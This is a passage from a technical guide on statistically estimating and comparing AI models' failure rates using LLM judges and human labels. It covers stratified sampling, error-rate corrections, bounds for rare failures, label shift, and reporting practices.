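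Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe replies from the model Alpaca-7B. Setting limits on the error rates reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and setting separate limits for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

A smaller squared error doesn't guarantee good coverage, because the method accepts some bias to reduce variance. When the limits come from the same labels as the estimate, they add no new information about the judge, and the paper's theory doesn't cover using the labels twice. Limits from a separate set of labels are easier to justify for an interval. The evaluator can show how much the estimated failure rate depends on the limits by recalculating it at each extreme.

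## Estimating rare failures

A set of 10,000 outputs contains 600 failures at the running example's 6% failure rate. Many serious failures are much rarer. At a rate of 0.1%, a set of that size would contain only ten, and even an accurate judge would flag far more harmless outputs than harmful ones.

### False alarms at low rates

Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. Its Youden's J is 0.89, three times that of the judge in the running example. Among 10,000 outputs, the judge flags nine of the ten failures and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless outputs. The hard count gives a failure rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false.

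The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the expected false alarms, which requires a very precise estimate of specificity. If the labelled sample gives a specificity of 0.991 instead of 0.990, the corrected rate is 0.21%, and if it gives 0.989, the corrected rate is below zero. To get a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the true rate, reviewers would have to label about 310,000 non-failures just to measure specificity. They could get the same precision by labelling 25,000 random outputs and ignoring the judge.

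*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. It shows that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate much more than misses do. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false and nearly doubles the measured rate. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 misses 10% of violations, and those misses lower the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its language-model labeller to raise as few false alarms as possible while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

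A soft total fails in the same way, because small errors in the scores of harmless outputs add up. If the true rate is 0.1% and the scores are too high by an average of 0.001, the soft total gives an estimate of 0.2%, twice the true rate. An error that small is hard to detect, since 1,000 labelled outputs would contain about one failure at a true rate of 0.1% and about two at 0.2%.

### Labelling some outputs in every score group

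An evaluator can avoid both problems by using the judge only to decide which outputs reviewers read, and taking the failure rate from the reviewers' labels. This is stratified sampling:

1. Divide the outputs into groups by score.
2. Label a random sample from every group, including the lowest.
3. Find the share of failures in each group's sample.
4. Multiply each share by the group's share of all outputs, and add up the results.

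A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the judge's scores only decide which group each output belongs to. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any split of the labels fixed in advance, as long as every group gets at least one label.

If a group holds a share W of the outputs, a share f of them fail, and reviewers label m of them, the variance of the estimate is

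sum over groups of W² · f(1 − f) / m.

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to W · √(f(1 − f)). Statisticians call this split Neyman allocation. The table shows this split for the running example with 500 labels, and the last column gives a typical result.

| Score | W | f | W · √(f(1 − f)) | Labels | Failures found |
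| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.126 | 373 | 7 |
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.037 | 109 | 33 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 18 | 16 |

The estimate is 0.90 × 7/373 + 0.08 × 33/109 + 0.02 × 16/18, or 5.9%. Without the weights, it would be 11.2% (56 failures in 500 outputs), because reviewers read a disproportionate number of high-scoring outputs.

The standard error is 0.75 points, compared with 1.06 points for 500 random labels. Matching it with random sampling would take about 990 labels. Splitting the labels in proportion to group size (450, 40 and 10) gives 0.85 points, about the same as prediction-powered inference (PPI) with calibrated scores and a random sample. Giving each group the same number of labels gives 1.02 points, hardly better than random sampling.

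The best split sends three quarters of the labels to the outputs the judge rates safest. That group is so large that an error of one percentage point in its failure rate moves the estimate by 0.9 points, while the same error in the highest-scoring group moves it by 0.02. It also contains 180 of the 600 failures. Reviewers still read only 4% of its outputs, compared with 14% of those scored 0.30, whose outcomes are the hardest to predict.

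Choosing which outputs to label helps even more when the true failure rate is 0.1%. The next table shows how many labels each method needs for a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. These counts are for the judge from the start of this section, when it has scored far more outputs than reviewers will label.

| Method | Labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen | 310,000 non-failures |
| Random labels alone | 25,000 |
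| PPI++ with random labels | 23,100 |
| Flagged and unflagged groups, best split | 4,200 |

PPI++ barely improves on an estimate from the labels alone because only about 1% of a random sample comes from the flagged outputs, where most of the failures are. The best split takes about 970 labels from the flagged outputs and 3,200 from the rest.

The standard error is misleading in this case. Only about 0.01% of unflagged outputs fail, so a sample of 3,200 contains no failures 72% of the time. The estimate is then about 0.09%, and the variance formula uses a failure rate of zero for unflagged outputs. If the sample contains a failure, the estimate rises to about 0.12%.

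### The cost of reviewing only flagged outputs

Labelling only flagged outputs misses every unflagged failure, even though reviewers find failures most often among flagged outputs. In the running example, reviewing all 200 flagged outputs would find 180 failures and give an estimated failure rate of 1.8%. This estimate would leave out the other 420 failures, and nothing in the results would show that they exist.

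The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter and applied it to 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but removed only 33% of the toxic ones. A company that reviewed only the removed comments would count about 1.9% of all comments as toxic, instead of 5.9%.

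The researchers then tested ways to estimate the toxic share of the remaining comments, which was 4.1%, to within a fifth of its value. The standard formula requires labelling about 2,250 randomly chosen comments. Stratified sampling, using scores from a small trained classifier, saved up to half of these labels in its best version and none in its worst. Wei and colleagues recommend forming groups with equal numbers of comments rather than equal ranges of scores, then labelling a small pilot sample in each group to decide how to split the remaining labels. When estimating the variation in a group, they add one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one, because a group whose pilot contained no toxic comments would otherwise seem to need no more labels.

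### Sampling in proportion to the score

An evaluator can also give each output its own chance of selection instead of sampling from groups. In the simplest version, this chance is proportional to the output's score. The scores in the running example add up to 600, so each draw picks a given output scored 0.90 with probability 0.90/600, 45 times the probability for an output scored 0.02.

To correct for the uneven chances, each failure found gets a weight of 1/(10,000 × its probability of selection), which is 0.06/s for a score of s. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws. Failures scored 0.90, 0.30 and 0.02 have weights of 0.067, 0.2 and 3, respectively.

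With 500 draws, reviewers would find about 198 failures, compared with 30 in a random sample. But the standard error is 1.06 points, exactly the same as for random sampling, and this equality holds for any calibrated scores. The few failures from the lowest group have such large weights that random variation in their number cancels the benefit of finding more failures.

Making each item's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its score reduces the standard error to 0.81 points. This is a version of Neyman's rule for single items. According to *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the ideal chance is proportional to the square root of an item's contribution to the variance.

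The greatest danger is a failure that the judge scores close to zero. Suppose the judge gives a threatening reply a score of 0.001. Reviewers will almost certainly never see it, but if they do, its weight of 60 adds 12 percentage points to an estimate from 500 draws. A simple safeguard is to make half of the draws completely at random. No weight can then exceed 2, so no single failure can add more than 0.4 points.

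Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly the score should influence the sampling. They simulated 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its number of views times its score raised to a power:

| Power of the score | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | baseline |
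| 1 | 1.9% | 46% narrower |
| 2 | not reported | a further 15% narrower |
| 4 | not reported | 2.9 times as wide as with power 1 |

With a power of 4, the interval was more than 1.5 times as wide as when the sampling ignored the score. The weights varied so much that the 10,000 labels gave about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones.

Sampling in proportion to the score worked well here because the simulated scores weren't calibrated. Harmless posts scored 0.2 on average and violations scored 0.8, so the weights varied much less than they would with calibrated scores. When the researchers made the scores worse at separating violations from harmless posts, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals became up to 63% wider.

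In production, this method increased the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. The system still flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted posts and sends those posts to experts. Experts review them because a language model supplies most of the labels, and mislabeling a heavily weighted post as a violation raises the estimate as much as a real violation would.

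### Experiments on how to split the labels

The best split depends on the failure rate in each group, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for dealing with this on 19 question-answering systems. Each system had answered the same 1,000 questions, and people had marked whether the cited source supported each answer. The researchers divided each system's answers into ten groups by an automatic checker's score and gave each method only 250 of the human labels per system.

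Splitting the labels in proportion to group size already gave much lower error than random sampling. For a system called RTR-2, random sampling's average squared error was 2.7 times that of proportional splitting. In eight comparisons on human preference datasets, it was 7% to 62% higher.

The next method used the scores to predict how much the labels would vary in each group, and split the labels by Neyman's rule. Compared with the proportional split, this lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by as much as 71.7% for others. For RTR-2, every label in the five lowest groups was the same, so moving labels from them to other groups lost no accuracy. For Post + rerank, the checker rated the answers in the top group as almost certainly supported, so the method reduced that group's labels from 25 to 5, even though 23% of those answers were unsupported.

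An overconfident judge can therefore direct labels away from the failures it misses. Moving all the predicted probabilities closer to an even split between outcomes reduced the squared error in 20 of 27 tests, while making them more extreme increased it in 26.

A pilot sample can reveal such mistakes, but small pilots are unreliable. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that a split learned from a small pilot can be less efficient than an equal split. Liu, Zou and colleagues used a fifth of the labels as a pilot to decide how to split the rest. Even when they pooled all the labels, the pilot-based split gave a larger squared error than the score-based split for all 19 systems. Averaging the two splits reduced the squared error for 17 systems, typically by about 7%, compared with the score-based split alone. On the preference datasets, the averaged split helped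 in only one of eight comparisons.

Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate can also introduce bias. If a group's pilot contains no failures, the group gets few further labels, so its estimate stays low. If the pilot contains too many failures, the group gets more labels, which bring the estimate back down. The estimated bias reached 1.8 percentage points for some systems. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate only 75% to 91% of the time with the learned split, and 88% to 94% with the averaged one. An evaluator who needs a reliable interval should use a split fixed before anyone reads an output.

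More elaborate methods choose individual answers to label, favouring those whose scores leave the most doubt, and then weight the results. One of these, RobustASI, had a smaller squared error than the same method with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but a smaller error than the simple proportional split for only four. A study that compares such a method only with random sampling can therefore make it look more useful than it is.

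In their active-testing experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues used a smaller model to predict which questions were difficult. The smaller model answered each question ten times, and they grouped the questions by how much its answers differed. In a test on exam questions, dividing the labels among the groups in proportion to their size reduced the squared error by 9% compared with random sampling. Their uneven split reduced it by 16%, close to the 17% possible with perfect knowledge of the groups. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

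Their rule adds 0.75 to each group's predicted standard deviation, which keeps the questions that look easiest from getting too few labels. Without this addition, a group with a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 would get five times as many labels per question as one with 0.1, rather than about 1.5 times as many. The researchers also tried weighting questions individually, but this did no better than random sampling. A question got a very large weight when the small model's prediction was confident but the question was difficult for the larger model.

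These experiments provide little evidence about rates near 0.1%, where 1,000 answers would contain one failure on average. At such rates, sampling in proportion to group size is relatively safe but inefficient, because few of the labels go to flagged outputs. A reasonable compromise is to label more of the flagged outputs while still giving most of the labels to the low-scoring group.

### When reviewers find no failures

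If reviewers label n random outputs and find no failures, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. With a failure rate of θ, the chance of finding none is (1 − θ)^n. An upper bound with 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, which gives θ ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 500 labels and no failures, the rate could still be 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels with no failures.

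The bound assumes that the outputs are independent. If a prompt that causes failures does so every time, ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts provide only 1,000 independent observations. The bound is then 0.3%, not the 0.03% that 10,000 independent outputs would give.

The same calculation applies to a single score group. In the earlier example with a true rate of 0.1%, reviewers would usually find no failures among 3,200 unflagged outputs. The failure rate in that group could still be as high as 3/3,200, or 0.09%. Adding the 0.09% from the flagged outputs gives an upper limit of about 0.18%, twice the estimate.

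A judge that finds no failures provides weaker evidence than reviewers who find none. An output is a failure that the judge flags with probability θ · Se, where Se is the sensitivity. Replacing θ with θ · Se in the calculation gives

θ ≈ 3 / (n · Se).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.30 flags none of n outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10/n. For 10,000 outputs that is 0.1%, compared with 0.03% if reviewers had labelled every output and found no failures. The judge in the running example would probably flag about 20 harmless outputs among these 10,000, but the 0.1% bound still holds if reviewers check every flagged output and find no failures.

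The judge's sensitivity is also uncertain. If the judge flagged 18 of 60 labelled failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 0.20, which raises the bound to about 15/n. The combined confidence is at least 90%, because the sensitivity limit and the bound can each be wrong 5% of the time. The labelled failures also have to resemble the ones the evaluator is looking for. A judge that catches 30% of crude threats may catch none of the subtle ones, in which case a lack of flags is no evidence that subtle threats are rare.

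Bounding a rate at one in a million takes about three million outputs without a failure, even if every label is correct. At such rates, generating enough outputs becomes a problem too. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for failures while the model is still writing. The method periodically shifts effort towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end in a failure, based on the model's internal representations. In experiments on safety-related tasks, it estimated the probability of rare failures more efficiently and reliably than ordinary sampling.

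## Reusing a correction on another model and comparing models

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator who has used them to correct one model's failure rate will want to reuse them for the next model. But those labels describe the old model's outputs, and the new model may fail much more or less often. Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani (2022), in *Multi-Label Quantification*, call such prevalence shifts ubiquitous, because people usually estimate a rate only when they think it may have changed. An old correction can remain valid after a prevalence shift if the properties of the judge that it relies on stay the same, and those properties differ between corrections.

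### What has to stay the same

A soft total, like any other method that learns the failure rate at each score, assumes that an output with a given score is as likely to fail as before. The Rogan–Gladen correction and its version for soft totals assume instead that the judge's scores are distributed as before among failures and among non-failures.

When the failure rate changes, both assumptions can hold only if the judge is perfect. If the judge treats failures and non-failures as before, Bayes' rule changes the odds of a failure at every score:

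new odds = old odds × [θ_new / (1 − θ_new)] / [θ_old / (1 − θ_old)].

Suppose the 6% in the running example is the old model's failure rate and a new model fails 1.5% of the time. The multiplier is then 0.24. If the judge spreads failures and non-failures over the three scores in the same proportions as before, 10,000 outputs from the new model look like this:

| Score | Outputs | Failures | Share that fail |
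| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 9,287 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.30 | 647 | 60 | 9.3% |
| 0.90 | 66 | 45 | 68% |

The scores were calibrated for the old model and are far too high for the new one. Using the old labels, the methods from earlier sections give these estimates:

| Method | Estimated failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Soft total | 4.4% |
| Hard count, threshold 0.5 | 0.66% |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI) with verdicts | 4.7% |
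| Rogan–Gladen | 1.5% |
| Soft total corrected for error rates | 1.5% |

The new model fails a quarter as often as the old one, but the soft total falls only from 6% to 4.4%, and would still be 3.9% if the new model never failed. PPI does no better, because it adds back the 4 points by which the judge undercounted the old model's failures.

The two error-rate corrections are right here because the example satisfies their assumption. Suppose instead that the prompts became safer and the chance of failure at each score stayed the same. The judge now gives 9,750 outputs a score of 0.02, 200 a score of 0.30 and 50 a score of 0.90, so there are 300 failures. The soft total gives the correct rate, 3%. Rogan–Gladen gives 1.0%, and the corrected soft total gives −2.4%.

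*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes these opposite errors. Assuming a stable failure rate at each score shrinks any change in the scores, while assuming a stable distribution of scores within each class amplifies it, sometimes so much that the estimate has to be clipped at 0% or 100%.

They suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking how the labels arise. A buyer who writes a product review already knows whether they recommend the product, and that opinion shapes the words. If recommendations become rarer, the remaining ones should still read like recommendations, so a classifier should score them as before. Whether other readers find the review helpful depends on the text, so the same text should be as likely to be helpful as before. By analogy, a factual error that a model makes and then writes up is like the buyer's opinion, while offensiveness is like helpfulness.

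Even in the second case, the failure rate at each score can change, because different kinds of output can receive the same score. In the earlier example, 400 suspected threats, 10% of them real, and 400 suspected false medical claims, 50% of them real, all scored 0.30. If the next set has 600 suspected threats and 200 suspected false claims at that score, and the percentage of each kind that is real stays the same, the failure rate among outputs scored 0.30 falls from 30% to 20%.

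The new scores can sometimes rule out, without any new labels, the assumption that the judge scores failures and non-failures the same way as before. With the safer prompts, 97.5% of outputs score 0.02, but the judge gave that score to only 93.8% of the old model's non-failures and 30% of its failures. Any mix of the two would have at most 93.8% of outputs at that score, so the judge must be scoring at least one class differently. The new scores alone can't rule out the assumption that the failure rate at each score is unchanged, because any set of scores is compatible with it.

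A few labels can help a great deal in deciding which assumption holds. In the first example, the 647 outputs scored 0.30 fail 9.3% of the time if the judge treats each class as before, and 30% of the time if the calibration is unchanged. A random sample of 50 of these outputs would contain about five failures in the first case and 15 in the second.

A better judge also makes the choice less important, as Wu and Resnick found in simulations. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.999, applying the old model's failure rate at each verdict to the new model would give an estimate of 1.8%, close to the true 1.5%. With the judge in the running example, the same method gives 4.9%.

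### Re-estimating the rate and the scores together

If the judge treats each class as before, an evaluator can also use Bayes' rule to update the scores. The difficulty is that the update requires the new failure rate, which is unknown. Expectation-maximisation, the procedure behind Dawid and Skene's model, solves this by alternating between the two. Saerens and colleagues proposed this use of it in 2002, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe the steps:

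1. Start with the old failure rate as a guess for the new one.
2. Use the guess and Bayes' rule to update the score of every new output.
3. Average the updated scores, and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the running example, the first guess of 6% leaves the scores unchanged, so the first round gives their average, the soft total of 4.4%. The next three rounds give 3.4%, 2.8% and 2.5%, and the estimate settles at 1.5% after about 20 rounds. The three scores end at 0.005, 0.09 and 0.68, matching the new failure rates in the first table. The evaluator gets repaired scores for individual outputs as well as the failure rate.

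Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood is concave, so the procedure can't get stuck at a second, lower peak. Its estimate can still be far off if its assumption is wrong. For the set with safer prompts, where 3% of outputs fail, it would estimate 0.2%.

The method also needs scores calibrated for the old model. The raw scores in the reliability table average 13%, although the failure rate was 6%. If an evaluator entered 6% as the old rate and ran the procedure on those same outputs, the estimate would rise to 100%. This happens because nearly half the outputs have a score of 0.10, which counts as evidence of failure when the old rate is 6%.

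Alexandari and colleagues recommend entering the average of the old scores instead of the share of failures among the old labels. If nothing has changed, the estimate then stays at its starting value. With these raw scores that value would be 13%, which is still wrong but no worse than the soft total.

In their experiments on images, including a medical test for eye disease, expectation-maximisation generally did better than methods based on a table of the classifier's errors, provided that calibration corrected scores that were too high or too low overall. Temperature scaling often failed to do this. Their preferred alternative is the same as Platt scaling when there are two classes.

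According to *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022), calibration only partially solves the problem of poor scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that Saerens and colleagues said the scores need to be reasonably accurate, but that later work rarely mentions this requirement.

### A simulation that favours error-rate corrections

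Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the labelled sample and the new outputs have different failure rates. They used the simulated judge described earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. Half of the new outputs were failures, while the failure rate in the labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. The formulas imply these average estimates of the true rate of 50%:

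| Method | 25% of labelled sample fail | 50% fail | 75% fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard count | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Labels alone | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| PPI | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Failure rate at each verdict | 34% | 50% | 68% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, as the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes. It therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether real judges' error rates stay the same across sets.

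Lee and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both sets. But they acknowledge that response length, style or the type of prompt could change the judge's error rates. If length is the problem, they suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, correcting each group and combining the results.

### Why a judge's errors don't cancel in a comparison

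An evaluator comparing two models might expect the judge's errors to cancel, since the same judge assesses both. If its error rates are the same for both models, part of the error does cancel. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of the difference simplifies to

(hard count of model A − hard count of model B) / J.

In the running example this is (2.0% − 0.66%) / 0.298, or 4.5 points, which matches the difference between 6% and 1.5%. The uncorrected hard counts would rank the models correctly but show a difference of only 1.3 points.

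The result is much worse if the judge's error rates differ. Suppose two models both fail 6% of the time, but the judge flags 0.2% of one model's harmless outputs and 1.2% of the other's. The hard counts are 2.0% and 2.9%. Dividing by J turns that false difference of 0.9 points into 3.2 points. Fiedler derives the general bias when an evaluator applies the old model's error rates to a new one:

bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J,

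where θ is the new model's failure rate and J is the value for the old model. When failures are rare, a change in specificity does far more damage. For the new model with a 1.5% failure rate, a fall in sensitivity from 0.30 to 0.20 would lower the estimate from 1.5% to 1.0%. A rise of just half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 3.2%.

PPI++ does not avoid this problem if the evaluator has labels for only one model. Fiedler proves that PPI++ is unbiased on the other model only if its weight is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

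Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true rates differed by 5 points. When the judge's J differed by just 0.05 between the models, intervals that used one set of error rates for both had poor coverage at moderate values of J. In a second set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest gap, the shared correction was more biased and had lower coverage than the uncorrected difference. PPI++ with labels from both models stayed close to its intended coverage as judge quality varied, and was fairly stable as the gap grew.

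### A comparison that pointed the wrong way

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. One third of the questions supplied the labelled sample, and the rest served as the test set. Gemma 3 answered 23.4% of the test questions wrongly and Qwen 28.2%, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer.

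The table gives the estimated advantage of Gemma 3 in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Labelled answers | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | none | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 239 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 478 | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
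| PPI++, labels from both models | about 239 | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, labels from both models | 478 | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

Correcting both models with the same error rates made a wrong comparison much worse. The judge, Mistral Large, wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, which had already given the uncorrected comparison the wrong sign. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 then more than doubled the error. The intervals excluded zero because they didn't account for the difference in the judge's error rates between the two models, which was the main source of error.

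The judge's instructions may explain part of the difference. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, but the reference label depended only on the final answer. If the judge failed a correct answer because its reasoning was thin, that would count as a false alarm, and one model may have given less complete explanations than the other. Models often differ in style, so the same thing could happen in many evaluations.

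PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the advantage, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. All four estimates depend on the same random split of the questions. Since PPI++ is unbiased over many splits, an unlucky split is a plausible explanation for these errors. The agreement between the two judges isn't independent evidence against the method, because they share that split.

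### Checking error rates for each model

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. In biology, with Mistral Large, J was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46 lower, a clear sign that J differed between the two models.

In maths the same check gave no clear warning, because the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The models were almost tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 points with Gemma 4 31B. The intervals for both of these estimates excluded zero. PPI++ with labels from both models gave estimates within about 1.2 points of the true difference, and its intervals included it.

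J can hide a serious problem because it is based on the sum of sensitivity and specificity. If one rises while the other falls, J may barely change, but the bias depends on the difference between the two changes, so their effects add up. On engineering questions, Mistral Large caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, while its specificity was slightly higher for Gemma 3. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction turned a true advantage of 1.2 points into one of 20.8 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer.

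A judge can estimate the difference between two models accurately and still be wrong about each model's failure rate. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. But they gave Gemma 3 a failure rate of 28%, when the true rate was 67%. The judge was about equally lenient with both models, so the errors happened to cancel.

An evaluator who labels outputs from the new model doesn't have to assume that the judge has the same error rates on both models, and may need fewer labels than expected. In the running example, suppose the evaluator measured the judge's error rates with 1,000 random labels from the old model. Applying those rates to the new model gives a standard error of 0.64 points, even if the assumption is correct. About 360 random labels from the new model would give the same precision without the judge.

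### Comparing models on the same prompts

Both models should answer the same prompts if possible, and the analysis should pair their outputs on each prompt. A prompt that makes both models fail doesn't help determine which is better, but it adds noise to an unpaired analysis.

Suppose reviewers label both models' outputs for 1,000 prompts. Model A fails on 60 prompts and model B on 40, and both counts include the 30 prompts on which both models fail. For each prompt, the evaluator records 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference in failure rates, 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.63 points and a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.2 points. Treating the two sets of outputs as independent would give a standard error of 0.97 points and an interval from 0.1 to 3.9 points.

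The same approach works with verdicts. Fiedler calculates the variance from the difference between the two verdicts on each prompt, and bootstraps by resampling prompts, keeping both models' outputs together. Pairing reduces only random error, so if the judge is harsher on one model, a paired analysis still estimates the wrong difference, but with a narrower interval around it.

### One calibration for many experiments

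Pinterest reuses a calibration on a much larger scale. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks how often users see certain kinds of content, such as AI-generated images, in about 100 experiments a day. Each experiment shows different versions of the service to different groups of users. Labelling fresh samples for every version every day would take about a billion language-model labels per category per year.

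The system instead divides posts into groups by the score of a lightweight classifier. It estimates the share of matching posts in each group from a labelled sample of the whole platform. For each version of the service, the system multiplies these shares by the proportion of views in each group and adds up the results. This is a soft total, so it assumes that posts with the same score are equally likely to match in every experiment.

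To support that assumption, the system refreshes the calibration as content changes, using new posts that the company already labels every day. Xu and colleagues also tested the assumption by comparing the estimates with direct language-model labels in about 300 audits. The system's 95% intervals contained the directly measured rate in 92% of them. Some misses are expected even with a perfect calibration, because the direct measurement has sampling error too. The audits don't test whether the language model agrees with people.

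Another check tested for false alarms using an experiment that only changed a menu icon and so should have had no effect. The system estimated that 3.39% of views matched the first content category without the change and 3.40% with it.

An experiment that removed high-scoring posts gave less reassuring results. Direct labelling showed that the filter lowered one category from 3.61% to 2.91% of views and another from 1.32% to 1.01%. The system's estimates fell further, from 3.81% to 2.78% and from 1.36% to 0.87%. Xu and colleagues describe the effects as similar in size, but the system overstated both drops by about half. They also say that every estimate fell within the interval from direct labelling, but the 0.87% estimate is below its interval, which starts at 0.91%.

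Sampling error could explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that the posts that replaced the removed ones scored just below the cutoff, so they were more likely to match than the average post in their group. An AI developer runs a similar risk when filtering outputs with a judge and then measuring the improvement with the same judge.

To detect small effects, the system calculates the daily difference between versions, using the same calibration for both. It then tests whether the difference has the same sign on more days than chance would explain, over at least ten days. In one experiment, direct labelling gave 3.83% and 3.67% for the two versions, a difference that was not significant. The system found a drop that averaged 0.16 percentage points across days, and its sign was consistent enough to give a p-value below 0.001. The same test on the menu experiment found no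 significant difference.

The daily test is sensitive because errors in the calibration are the same every day, so they don't add noise to the comparison. But if the calibration is wrong for one version of the service, it creates a false difference in the same direction every day, which the test can't distinguish from a real one. A small p-value is strong evidence that the scores changed, but confirming that the content changed requires labels from both versions.

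Xu and colleagues found that one calibration worked well across countries. It can fail across subjects, because a post about art may be more or less likely to be AI-generated than a post about home decoration with the same score. They propose testing whether the match rates differ between segments, and giving a segment its own calibration when it has enough labels. For segments with few labels, they suggest pulling the segment's rates towards the overall ones. The system doesn't yet choose between these options automatically.

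## Reporting a failure rate and reading a published one

A reader who sees only "6% of outputs failed" can't tell whether the figure is a raw count, a soft total or a corrected rate. Fiedler says it is common to publish raw judge outputs without a correction or an interval. A few more sentences would let readers check the figure, and often recalculate it.

### What to put in the report

| Item | What to state | What a reader can't check without it |
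| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | the property, the unit (claim, reply, conversation or user) and the population | whether two published rates measure the same thing |
| Outputs | how many, how the evaluator chose the prompts, how many answers per prompt | whether the rate applies outside the test |
| Judge | model version, full prompt, what it could see | whether a new rate reflects a new judge |
| Aggregation | average score or count of verdicts, with the threshold | which way the raw figure is likely to be wrong |
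| Labels | how many, how chosen, who gave them, how many were failures | whether the labels represent the outputs |
| Judge's errors | sensitivity and specificity as counts, or a reliability table | whether the judgements carry information |
| Correction | the method, and the raw figure beside it | which assumptions the estimate rests on |
| Interval | its level and the sources of uncertainty it includes | whether chance could explain a difference |

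The meaning of a failure rate depends on its unit, such as a claim or a reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes GPT-5's tests and safeguards, includes several "hallucination rates" for the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. In the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the model's factual claims contain errors, and 4.8% of its replies contain at least one major error. These rates are 65% and 78% lower, respectively, than those of its predecessor, o3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate without web access was 40%.

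Fiedler gives a checklist of seven items:

1. State the target and whether the figure is corrected.
2. Separate estimates for one model from comparisons between models.
3. Describe the labelled sample, and justify any reuse of it for another model.
4. Give intervals and say what randomness they represent.
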